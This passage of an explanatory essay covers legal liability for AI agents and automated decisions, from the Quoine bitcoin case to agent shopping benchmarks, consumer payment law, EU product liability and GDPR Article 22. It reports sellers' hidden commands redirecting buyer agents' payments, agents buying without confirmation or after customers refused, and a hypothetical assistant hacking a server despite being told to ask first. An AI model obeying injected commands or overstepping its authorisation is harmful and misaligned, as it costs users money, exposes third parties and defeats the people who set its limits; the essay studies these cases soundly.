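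Lord Mance dissented. He agreed that the trades weren't void for a mistake about their terms, but would have let Quoine set them aside in equity, the more flexible part of the law. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and the email showed that Boonen had recognised a serious error at once. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, so traders should not have to accept whatever an obviously malfunctioning system does. He noted that the majority's rule would lead to the same result even if nobody was at fault, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

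The majority's best argument is that the traders chose a system in which nobody reviewed a trade before it took effect, and that they could have bargained for a right to cancel. Letting courts review trades later would also make completed trades harder to rely on. Lord Mance replied that the law of mistake exists partly for situations that contracts don't cover. He would have refused to undo trades if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin, which partly addresses the concern about reliance. His result seems fairer on these facts because B2C2 had not expected such a profit and nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm anyone.

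### When the programmer cannot foresee the output

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Its designer's intentions were so a reasonable guide to what the program would do. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Quoine* therefore doesn't settle how courts should treat AI agents, but applying its rule to them shows where the rule fails.

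Suppose a hotel's system lists a $400 suite at $4. A travel company's AI agent notes in its log that the price is probably an error, and books 40 nights before the hotel can correct it. The "programmer" could be the developer that trained the language model or the employee who told the agent to find cheap rooms. The developer knew nothing about the hotel, and the employee may not have thought about pricing errors. If only their knowledge counts, the company can keep the rooms. If an employee had made the booking and recognised the error, that employee's knowledge would normally count as the company's. Under the majority's rule, a company could therefore benefit from leaving such purchases to software.

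A court could narrow this gap without abandoning the rule. The majority also took into account what the person running the program learned before the contract was made, so an employee who read the log in time could not claim ignorance. An instruction to look for pricing errors would be strong evidence of an intention to exploit them. Neither point helps the hotel if the instruction was innocent and nobody read the log.

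Lord Mance's test works better because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer. A reasonable person who saw a $400 suite for $4 would suspect an error. Article 8 of the Model Law could lead to the same result, but it is less clear what a party "could reasonably be expected to have known" when its staff were asleep. UNCITRAL's guide refers to a reasonable person in the same situation, but doesn't specify whether that person is assumed to be awake and looking at the screen. The drafters considered a rule for determining the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system, but left the question to judges.

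### A refundable flight under $600

Consumers can now use agents that could make such mistakes on their behalf. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in a month and a half.

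Suppose a traveller in the US tells her software agent to book a refundable flight for less than $600. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $580 on an airline's website. The mistake may cost her nothing if she takes the trip, but she could lose up to $580 if she has to cancel.

She probably has a binding contract with the airline. Under Section 14 of UETA, a contract can be formed even if no person reviewed the purchase, and the agent was acting for her. US contract law can release a party from a one-sided mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, but the airline saw only an ordinary order at an advertised price. Section 10 is unlikely to help her, because she made no typing error and the website probably had a review page.

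She may be able to cancel if she notices quickly. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines either to hold a reservation for 24 hours without payment or to allow cancellation within 24 hours for a full refund, if the customer books at least a week before departure. The rule doesn't apply to online travel agencies, so she may not have this option if the agent booked through one.

After that, she might turn to her bank. For debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised only if someone else initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Under the official commentary, a cardholder who lets someone else use her card is fully liable for that person's transfers, even those that exceed the permission, until she tells the bank that the person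 is no longer authorised. It is unsettled whether software can count as such a person. If it can't, the payment looks like the traveller's own, so she probably loses either way.

A credit card gives her more kinds of protection, but they don't fit this case well. The Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. By giving the agent her card details, she made it look authorised to the airline, and she received a ticket. She can dispute a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the airline delivered the ticket it advertised. Sometimes she can also hold the card issuer to a claim she has against a seller, but she has no good claim against the airline.

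Both laws deal mainly with theft and sellers' failures, so they would help her more if a thief had stolen her card details from the agent than if the agent had misread her instruction. For a debit card, her loss from theft would generally be limited to $50 if she reported it within two business days of discovering it.

Sellers can make their position even clearer in their terms. In March 2026, the US retail chain Target introduced terms that treat a purchase by a customer's authorised AI agent as the customer's own. This costs the customer little if the agent picks the wrong lamp and the shop accepts returns. But an airline with a similar term could use it against a customer who argued that the agent had exceeded its authority.

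The card networks' private rules can go further than the law. Visa and Mastercard let a cardholder's bank reverse a payment, for example because of fraud or because the seller did not properly disclose a restriction on refunds. If the airline's page clearly described the fare as non-refundable, the traveller would probably lose this dispute too. Her case would be stronger if the airline had sent the agent a list of fares that left out the refund terms.

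Both networks have also created programmes for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, which replace the card number with a digital token linked to a particular agent. The token can prove that her agent made the payment, which nobody disputes. Her remaining option is to claim against the company that supplied the agent, but its terms may well disclaim responsibility for such errors.

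### How well agents buy

Experiments suggest that mistakes like this one are common, although most of the experiments used simulated shops and some tested models that are now old. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 11 agents, in 22 configurations, on 291 tasks that involved filling a basket within a budget and using coupons. The best configuration completed 61.2% of the tasks. Agents had particular trouble when requirements for several products added up, or when they had to choose between coupons that couldn't be combined.

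Many errors came from not checking. Of 69 failures analysed in *Shopping Companion* (2026), 27 involved product features that the agent had not verified, often because it relied on the product's title. An agent that reads "flexible fare" in a heading without opening the conditions would make the same kind of mistake. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), where a language model played the customer, nearly 80% of the errors at the "buy now" step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the customer had refused.

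Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied when an agent should buy without asking. They compared 16 models with 15 people on shopping and hotel-booking scenarios. They started from a favourable offer and changed one thing at a time, such as removing product information, making the sale final or adding time pressure. For 270 cases, people playing the customer chose whether the agent should refrain from buying, ask first or buy automatically, and they most often chose "ask first".

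The models were too ready to buy, sometimes even after reporting that the necessary evidence was missing. They also differed greatly. When the only problem was that the seller was new and had no ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, two Gemini 2.5 models bought in 23% and 27% of cases, and the least cautious models bought in 93% to 100%. The instructions may have encouraged these purchases by telling the models that the user didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary, though real users may give much the same instruction.

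People also disagreed about when to ask. After learning from 30 to 40 of one person's answers, a simple model predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, better than any combination of prompt and language model that Shimizu and colleagues tried. But what it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels, so an agent would need new examples for each kind of purchase. The participants were playing a role with no money at stake, and they might have been more cautious with their own money.

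### How well agents negotiate

A buyer's agent may also have to bargain with a seller's agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, from electronics to property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller was given an estimated wholesale price. The buyer was given one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price, and was told to reject any deal it couldn't afford.

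Some buyers broke this instruction. The share of over-budget deals ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. All of these deals occurred when the budget was below the retail price, where the agent should often have declined to buy. Sellers accepted prices below cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases.

Large budgets caused a different problem. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Even when this did not happen, buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. The budget that produced the hardest bargaining led to an average discount nearly 9 percentage points higher than the budget that produced the softest.

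Having the weaker model also cost money. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing they examined. Buyers with weaker models paid a strong seller about 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. Weak sellers lost more, receiving about 7% to 14% less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did. This suggests that a company gains more from a better model when selling than when buying. The comparison excluded failed negotiations and the models are long out of date, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the two sides.

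*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. The customers wanted particular dishes from a restaurant or services from a contractor. A purchase had value only if it met all the customer's requirements, and it was worth more at a lower price. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result.

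The models did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

Agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Even the strongest models in the study had this preference. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices. Some sellers tried to manipulate the agents with false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, but hidden commands often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller models to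 the dishonest seller. Newer models may resist better, but a buyer can't assume so without testing.

### Comparing the safeguards

No single safeguard would have prevented both the flight mistake and the *Quoine* trades.

| Safeguard | Non-refundable flight for $580 | Trades at 250 times the market rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | No help, since $580 is below $600 | Could have capped the buyers' loss |
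| Confirmation before payment | Works if the screen shows the refund terms | Too slow for every trade, but possible for extreme prices |
| Cooling-off period | Works if she notices in time and the rule applies | Could have allowed a reversal before the bitcoin moved on |
| Price sanity check | No help, since the price is normal | Would have blocked the trades |
| Record of what was authorised | Shows that the agent departed from the instruction | Shows how each program was set, but not which party should bear the loss |

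A spending limit, like a shop's refund limit, belongs in the payment software and not just in the agent's instructions. Some buyers in the negotiation experiment revealed their spending limits to the seller. The limit should cover total spending over a period as well as each purchase, because an agent with a limit of $600 per purchase can still spend $6,000 on ten flights.

Confirmation costs the user time, so it makes sense to ask only when a mistake would be expensive. If $q$ is the chance that the agent has chosen wrongly, $L$ the loss that the user couldn't recover and $c$ the cost of interrupting her, the agent should ask when

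$$qL > c$$

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and an interruption costs the user the equivalent of 50 cents. For the non-refundable flight, the expected loss is 2% of $580, or $11.60, so the agent should ask. For a $20 bottle of detergent that costs $3 to return, the expected loss is 6 cents, so the agent should buy it without asking. The confirmation must also show the terms that matter. The message "Flight found for $580. Book it?" would probably have led the traveller to approve the wrong ticket.

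Cooling-off periods help with mistakes the user discovers later, but they have large gaps. In the EU, consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for specific dates. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases. Sellers also bear much of the cost of cancellations and may pass it on through higher prices.

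A price sanity check compares each price with a reference from a source independent of the system that might fail, and stops the purchase if the difference is too large. Quoine's own order list was useless as a reference because the problem arose when that list shrank. The check also has to stop trading when it can't obtain a reference. B2C2's program instead used a preset price so that it could continue. That happened to benefit B2C2, but a similar fallback on the buying side could have ruined it.

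A record should contain the user's instruction, the offer and terms the agent saw, and any approval the user gave. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Bansal and colleagues describe as the work of more than 60 organisations, uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for this. The signature makes later changes detectable, so the traveller could prove she had asked for a refundable fare. That would help her against the company that supplied the agent, but not against an airline that never saw the instruction. If the airline had received the mandate before it sold the ticket, it would have had reason to know the agent was making a mistake, and the traveller would have a much better argument for cancelling the contract.

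## Who answers for a wrong outcome

Suppose the customer who wants to borrow €8,000 uploads a payslip showing €3,000 a month. The lender's document-reading software, which a vendor supplied, records this as her yearly income. A knock-out rule excludes anyone earning less than €15,000 a year, so she is refused within seconds. She borrows elsewhere at a rate five percentage points higher, which costs her about €800 extra over four years.

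"Who is accountable?" could mean whose act the refusal was, who is to blame for it, or who bears the €800, and the answers can differ. The refusal was the lender's act, for much the same reason that Air Canada couldn't avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said. The blame may lie with a developer at the vendor who never tested a monthly payslip, with a manager at the lender who skipped the trial run, or with nobody. The applicant bears the €800 unless the law requires someone else to cover it or the lender chooses to.

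The easiest question to settle is usually whose act it was. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In English law, employers normally answer for their employees' negligence even if they did nothing wrong themselves, which lawyers call vicarious liability. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system has no legal duties to breach (SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026)). If a careless clerk harms someone to whom she owes a duty of care, her employer has to pay compensation. Replacing her with software can remove that way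 of getting compensation, because the victim then has to find a careless person or firm behind the software's mistake.

### How the questions go unanswered

In an automated process, often no person knew about the case. A clerk who read "€3,000 a month" on the payslip and refused the loan anyway could be asked why, but nobody at the lender read the payslip. Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. US computer-crime laws, for example, generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which Dickinson Wright considers hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

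Several firms may also each have controlled part of the system. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through a hypothetical case. Alice tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The assistant needs a document with her details, but the cloud provider's server is down, so it hacks into the server and exposes strangers' files. Alice has told it to ask before any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the assistant describes the hack as high-impact but notes that she is asleep and that the class might fill up.

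The model's developer shaped its general behaviour but knew nothing about Alice. The company that sold the assistant knew what people would use it for but had less power to change the underlying model. The browser tool worked correctly. The lawyers IMDA convened thought it possible that everyone had taken reasonable care and the hack had happened anyway.

Even if somebody was careless, the victim needs evidence of it. If the lender stored only "refused: income too low", nobody can tell whether the software misread the payslip or the applicant mistyped a figure. Some members of the Singapore group thought claimants would find it almost impossible to show what went wrong inside a machine-learning system. Others thought courts could adapt, as they have with other complicated evidence. For loan applications, the second view is probably right in most cases, provided the lender keeps the payslip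 and the figure the software took from it. Anyone could then compare the two and see, for example, that the software recorded 3,000 instead of 36,000, without examining the neural network.

Contracts can shift the loss as well. If the model's developer, the vendor and the deployer each disclaim responsibility to the next party in line, the customer bears the loss. IMDA's group wanted more study of what limits such disclaimers should have.

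### The reviewer who takes the blame

Organisations sometimes blame the wrong person for a failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described how people blame a human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed it.

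One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish argues that the headlines left out the designers, managers and regulators who had made those mistakes likely.

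She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A lender can create the same position without meaning to. Suppose it has an employee confirm 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, one every two minutes. For one applicant, her screen shows "annual income: €3,000" but not the payslip. When the applicant complains, the file records that she confirmed the refusal. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that such reviewers are expected to take responsibility for decisions they have no power over, and that the responsibility belongs with the executives and engineers who design the process. That seems right as long as the reviewer couldn't have done better. If she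 had the payslip on her screen, enough time and the authority to overturn the refusal, she deserves some of the blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that sometimes nobody can fairly take the blame. It can be set out in five premises:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only for what she could control. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
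2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for using it. If it does something else, the manufacturer answers.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates. Its makers can't fully check what it has learned or predict what it will do, and it has to make some errors in order to learn.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or would need an expert who costs too much.
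5. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't handle the same tasks.

He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly held responsible for them. In his example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings after installation.

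The first four premises produce the gap, and the fifth only rules out the obvious solution of no longer using the machines. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society then shares the cost, as when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. He worries that such cases will become common.

The main reply is that deploying an unpredictable system is itself an act, and the deployer controls it by choosing whether to use the system, for which cases, and with what safeguards. Some members of IMDA's group argued that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so the firms that build and use them can be taken to have foreseen and accepted that risk. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he writes that a manufacturer might answer for selling such lifts if it didn't properly advertise the dangers. But he treats this as a separate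 point and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell.

He also argues that statistics don help decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee against errors. That is true for a single stranded executive, but a lender deciding whether to switch on its software doesn't need to know which applicants' payslips it will misread. If a trial shows that the software misreads three payslips in 1,000, the lender knows that about 300 of its next 100,000 applicants will have the wrong income on file. It therefore knows the relevant fact and can choose differently, which is all the first premise requires.

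### Trying both arguments on the refused loan

The gap argument doesn't excuse this lender. The third premise is false here because the document reader and the income rule don't change during operation. The lender could have found the fault by testing a few monthly payslips. The fifth premise is also false, since clerks read payslips for decades.

In a harder version of this case, the lender had tested 50,000 payslips, found no such error, and let applicants correct the figures before submitting them. The software then misread an unusual layout in a way nobody had seen before, and the applicant overlooked the mistake. The lender still chose to run a risk, but taking a reasonable risk with reasonable precautions isn't usually blameworthy, so Matthias seems right about blame in this case.

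The lender did nothing wrong, but that doesn't mean the applicant should bear the €800. The lender saved money on all the applications and can spread the cost of the occasional error across them, while she can't. Those are good reasons for it to pay. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because the law can assign a cost without blaming anyone.

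Courts also require less foresight than his first premise suggests. In negligence, a firm generally needs to have foreseen the type of harm but not how it came about. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have expected theft, but it could expect a trading agent to cause financial losses. The English position is similar, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. Under the taskforce's statement, a deployer is liable for harm from autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Foreseeability depends on the system's abilities, its autonomy and how closely someone should have supervised it.

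The reply to Matthias therefore works best for systems with a narrow job. A wrong refusal is the kind of error to expect from software that refuses applications. A break-in by an assistant booking a class is much less like anything its seller expected, and IMDA's paper admits that "something unforeseen will happen" is too vague to count as a type of harm.

### Who pays for the errors

Suppose a firm saves £4 per inquiry by letting a chatbot answer, and 8% of customers each lose £60 because of a wrong answer. Customers then lose an average of £4.80 per inquiry, which exceeds the firm's saving and leaves society 80 pence worse off per inquiry. If the customers bear their own losses, the firm's accounts show only the £4 saving.

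Liability changes this calculation. Let $s$ be the saving, $q$ the share of customers harmed, $L$ the loss to each, and $r$ the fraction of these losses that the firm has to pay back. The firm's gain per inquiry is

$$s - r\,q\,L$$

The firm gains £4 per inquiry from the chatbot if it repays none of its customers' losses ($r = 0$), but it loses 80 pence if it repays all of them ($r = 1$), and would then keep its staff. It breaks even at $r = 4/4.80$, so it has to repay more than 83% of the losses before it gives up the chatbot. Few people will go to court over £60. If one in ten of the customers who lose money gets it back, the firm pays 48 pence per inquiry and still gains £3.52.

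(The example assumes that employees would have made no such errors. If they would have cost 2% of customers the same £60, the chatbot's extra harm is £3.60 per inquiry and society comes out 40 pence ahead. A deployer can't do this sum without measuring how often its staff are wrong.)

Liability also affects how carefully a firm automates. Suppose a check costing 50 pence per inquiry would halve the errors, saving customers £2.40. A chatbot with the check would leave society £1.10 better off per inquiry. The firm will buy the check only if it pays for more than about 21% of customers' losses, because only then do its own savings exceed 50 pence. A fairly modest increase in successful claims could be enough to make the firm improve the chatbot, even if it would take far more to make the firm withdraw it. Class actions like the one over Robodebt, or a duty to refund every affected customer once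 an error comes to light, would raise the share of losses that firms pay for without each customer having to sue.

Firms that had to pay for errors regardless of fault would still have a strong reason to test. A careful company would pay as much for each error as a careless one, but it would make fewer errors. In the example, it would pay £2.40 per inquiry instead of £4.80. Some critics, including the technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, say such a rule would weaken firms' reasons to test because both companies would face the same exposure. A better objection, which IMDA's group also raised, is that customers may take less care if someone else always pays.

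Sometimes the vendor can prevent an error more cheaply than the deployer. Suppose the vendor could correct a fault for £100,000, and its customers handle 10 million inquiries a year. The correction would cost one penny per inquiry in the first year, compared with 50 pence if each deployer ran its own check. In that case, the vendor should ultimately pay for the error. But if the chatbot is quoting an outdated returns page, the deployer should pay, because the vendor can't know the page is outdated.

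Customers can't be expected to work out what caused a wrong outcome. It is simpler for them to claim from the firm they dealt with, which can then recover the money from its vendor. This works only if the firm's contract lets it recover the money. IMDA's paper discusses a version of this in which one firm pays the victim first and then seeks contributions from the others.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

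The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is the biggest change in Europe, but it does little for the refused applicant. It makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault, and it treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A deployer that develops software for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

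Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It doesn't cover pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't result from one of these kinds of damage. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't create liability by themselves either. So the directive might help someone whose AI agent deleted her family photographs, but not someone who paid €800 more for a loan or lost £60 because of a chatbot. Someone with a purely financial loss like these would need another basis for a claim, such as contract, negligence or data protection law.

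Its rules on evidence are more generous to claimants. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep usable records, and a similar rule would have helped wrongly refused applicants too.

Some countries are late in adopting the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so in June 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

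The AI Liability Directive, a second EU law proposed in 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, which might have filled part of the gap. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, writes that the European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, which leaves such claims to each country's own law.

In Britain, strict product liability typically covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, according to SCL. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposes extending this liability to software and AI systems, but it runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report isn't due until late 2027. The taskforce sees no need for a special AI liability law. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between businesses and negligence to be the main route where there is no contract.

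The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Dickinson Wright describes a Senate bill announced on 1 October 2026, the AI Agent Accountability Act, but it targets agents that hack into systems. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an employment case closer to the refused loan, a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed on the theory that a vendor of hiring software can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. If that theory succeeds, vendors that make decisions for their customers may have to answer directly to the people they reject.

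Vendors' contracts, by contrast, place responsibility on the customer. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking whether they are accurate, with human review "as appropriate". Dickinson Wright reports that a major provider's updated terms likewise make business customers solely responsible for the AI's mistakes. There is a reasonable case for such clauses, since the maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use. But they also make the deployer responsible for errors that only the vendor could have fixed, which leaves the vendor little financial reason to fix them.

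Deployers can't assume that insurance will cover a wrong outcome. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses, drafted by the data firm Verisk, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a wrongly refused loan would probably fall outside them anyway. Professional liability cover is more relevant, but at least one insurer, W. R. Berkley, has drafted a broad AI exclusion for that too.

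Singapore is still discussing the question. Most of IMDA's group, which had more than 20 members and included people from Google, Meta and OpenAI, thought that existing contract and negligence law could handle many cases. The paper makes no recommendations, but it lists ideas for helping people with little bargaining power, such as faster ways to settle disputes, duties to keep records, and legal presumptions that would spare victims from proving everything themselves. It leaves open who should bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen.

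### What to settle before the system starts

Since the law leaves so much open, a deployer should settle some of it beforehand, starting by naming an owner for the system. When Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, its minister Josephine Teo said that companies must assign internal roles and responsibilities for the agents (The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*). The owner should be one person, senior enough to switch the system off without asking permission, and should receive the complaints and the results of appeals. A reviewer who confirms refusals all day can't do this job. Warnings about the system should go to the owner in writing, and the owner should answer in writing. This avoids having to ask later which director was told, as happened in Michigan.

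The deployer also needs a record of each decision, containing at least:

- the data as the applicant sent it, the data as the software read it, and the source of anything that came from elsewhere
- the versions of the model, instructions, rules and policy pages in use at that moment
- the score, the cut-off and the rule that produced the outcome, or every tool call if an agent handled the case
- the exact message the applicant received, with the date
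- whether a person looked at the case before the outcome took effect, what her screen showed, how long she spent on it and whether she could change the outcome
- any later complaint, correction or payment

The entry about the person protects reviewers as well as applicants. It would also have shown whether an examiner or the software made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk in Michigan. For an AI agent, the model's written reasoning is worth keeping, but IMDA's paper warns that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The inputs and tool calls are better evidence. A simple test of the records is to give 20 old files to an employee who didn't build the system and ask her to explain each outcome from the record alone.

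The contract with the vendor should specify who pays when the vendor's component causes an error, including the cost of finding and correcting all the earlier cases. A liability cap equal to a few months' fees does little if one fault affects 50,000 applicants. The deployer also needs notice before the vendor changes the model, a right to test the new version first, information about known weaknesses, and access to logs if a customer sues.

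Small deployers often can't negotiate any of this. They can still compare vendors' terms before buying, and they should count the losses they would have to cover as part of the price. For the chatbot that harms 8% of customers, these losses would add £4.80 to the cost of every inquiry.

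## Rights to a human decision, an explanation and an appeal

The lender's software recorded the applicant's monthly pay as her yearly income, and she may never recover her €800. It would help her more if an employee looked at the payslip before she borrowed elsewhere. In the European Union, her right to this human review comes mainly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

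### Article 22 in five steps

A deployer can apply Article 22 by asking five questions in order:

1. Is there a decision about a person? The GDPR protects individuals, so a limited company can't rely on Article 22 when a bank refuses it a loan.
2. Is the decision based solely on automated processing? Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". An employee who approves every score doesn't change the answer.
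3. Does the decision have a legal effect, or a similarly significant one? Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the other kind.
4. Does an exception apply? There are three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the deployer needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.
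5. Are the safeguards in place? Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards of its own.

Article 22 applies only if the answer to all of the first three questions is yes. The decision is then unlawful unless it passes steps four and five. The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, so a deployer can break the law even if nobody complains. Without that ruling, the article's wording, a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, could mean that people have to object first.

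### A refused loan and a refused refund

The first three questions are easy to answer for the loan. Software refused the applicant within seconds, nobody read her payslip, and the preamble specifically mentions this kind of refusal.

The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but it may struggle to show that automation was "necessary", since clerks decided loans for generations. It could argue that no staff could handle its volume of online applications. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so relying on it is risky if people who refuse get no loan. A lender can solve that problem by offering a slower process in which an employee decides. In either case, the applicant needs a real way to reach someone who can reopen her file.

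A newer law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, strengthens her position. EU countries have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. It lets a consumer ask for human intervention whenever a check of her creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if an employee took part. She can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review of the decision.

The refund is harder to classify. Suppose the shop's AI agent refuses to take back the €90 coffee machine after 40 days. No employee took part in this decision, but losing €90 probably affects most customers less seriously than being refused credit. National Law Review nevertheless lists refused returns among the uses that businesses should check. Whether Article 22 applies may depend on the amount and the customer's circumstances. It is much more likely to apply if a travel company's software refuses to refund a €4,000 holiday,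 or if a shop's software bars a customer from all future purchases. If it doesn't apply, the customer still has her ordinary consumer rights and, in some places, the right to reach a person in customer service.

### When a score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from another company. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay and supplies it to banks and others. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the case arose after a consumer who had been refused credit because of his score asked SCHUFA to explain how the score worked and to delete his data.

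If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, he would have struggled to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but could say that the decision was the bank's, and the bank didn't know how the score had been calculated. The court wanted to close this "lacuna in legal protection", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

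In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. TLT, a law firm, notes that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judgment extends Article 22 to vendors that had thought of themselves as only supplying information. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores tenants for landlords or ranks job applicants for employers. The judgment doesn't ban credit scores, however. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met the other requirements.

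The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but a deployer can measure its own reliance on a score. A bank that refuses 97% of applicants with a score below 40, whatever else is in their files, draws strongly on the score. If it refuses only 55% of them because underwriters often find good reasons to lend, the score looks more like one piece of evidence among several.

### What an explanation must contain

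The second major case concerned a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, an Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had rated her, but it objected that this was a trade secret.

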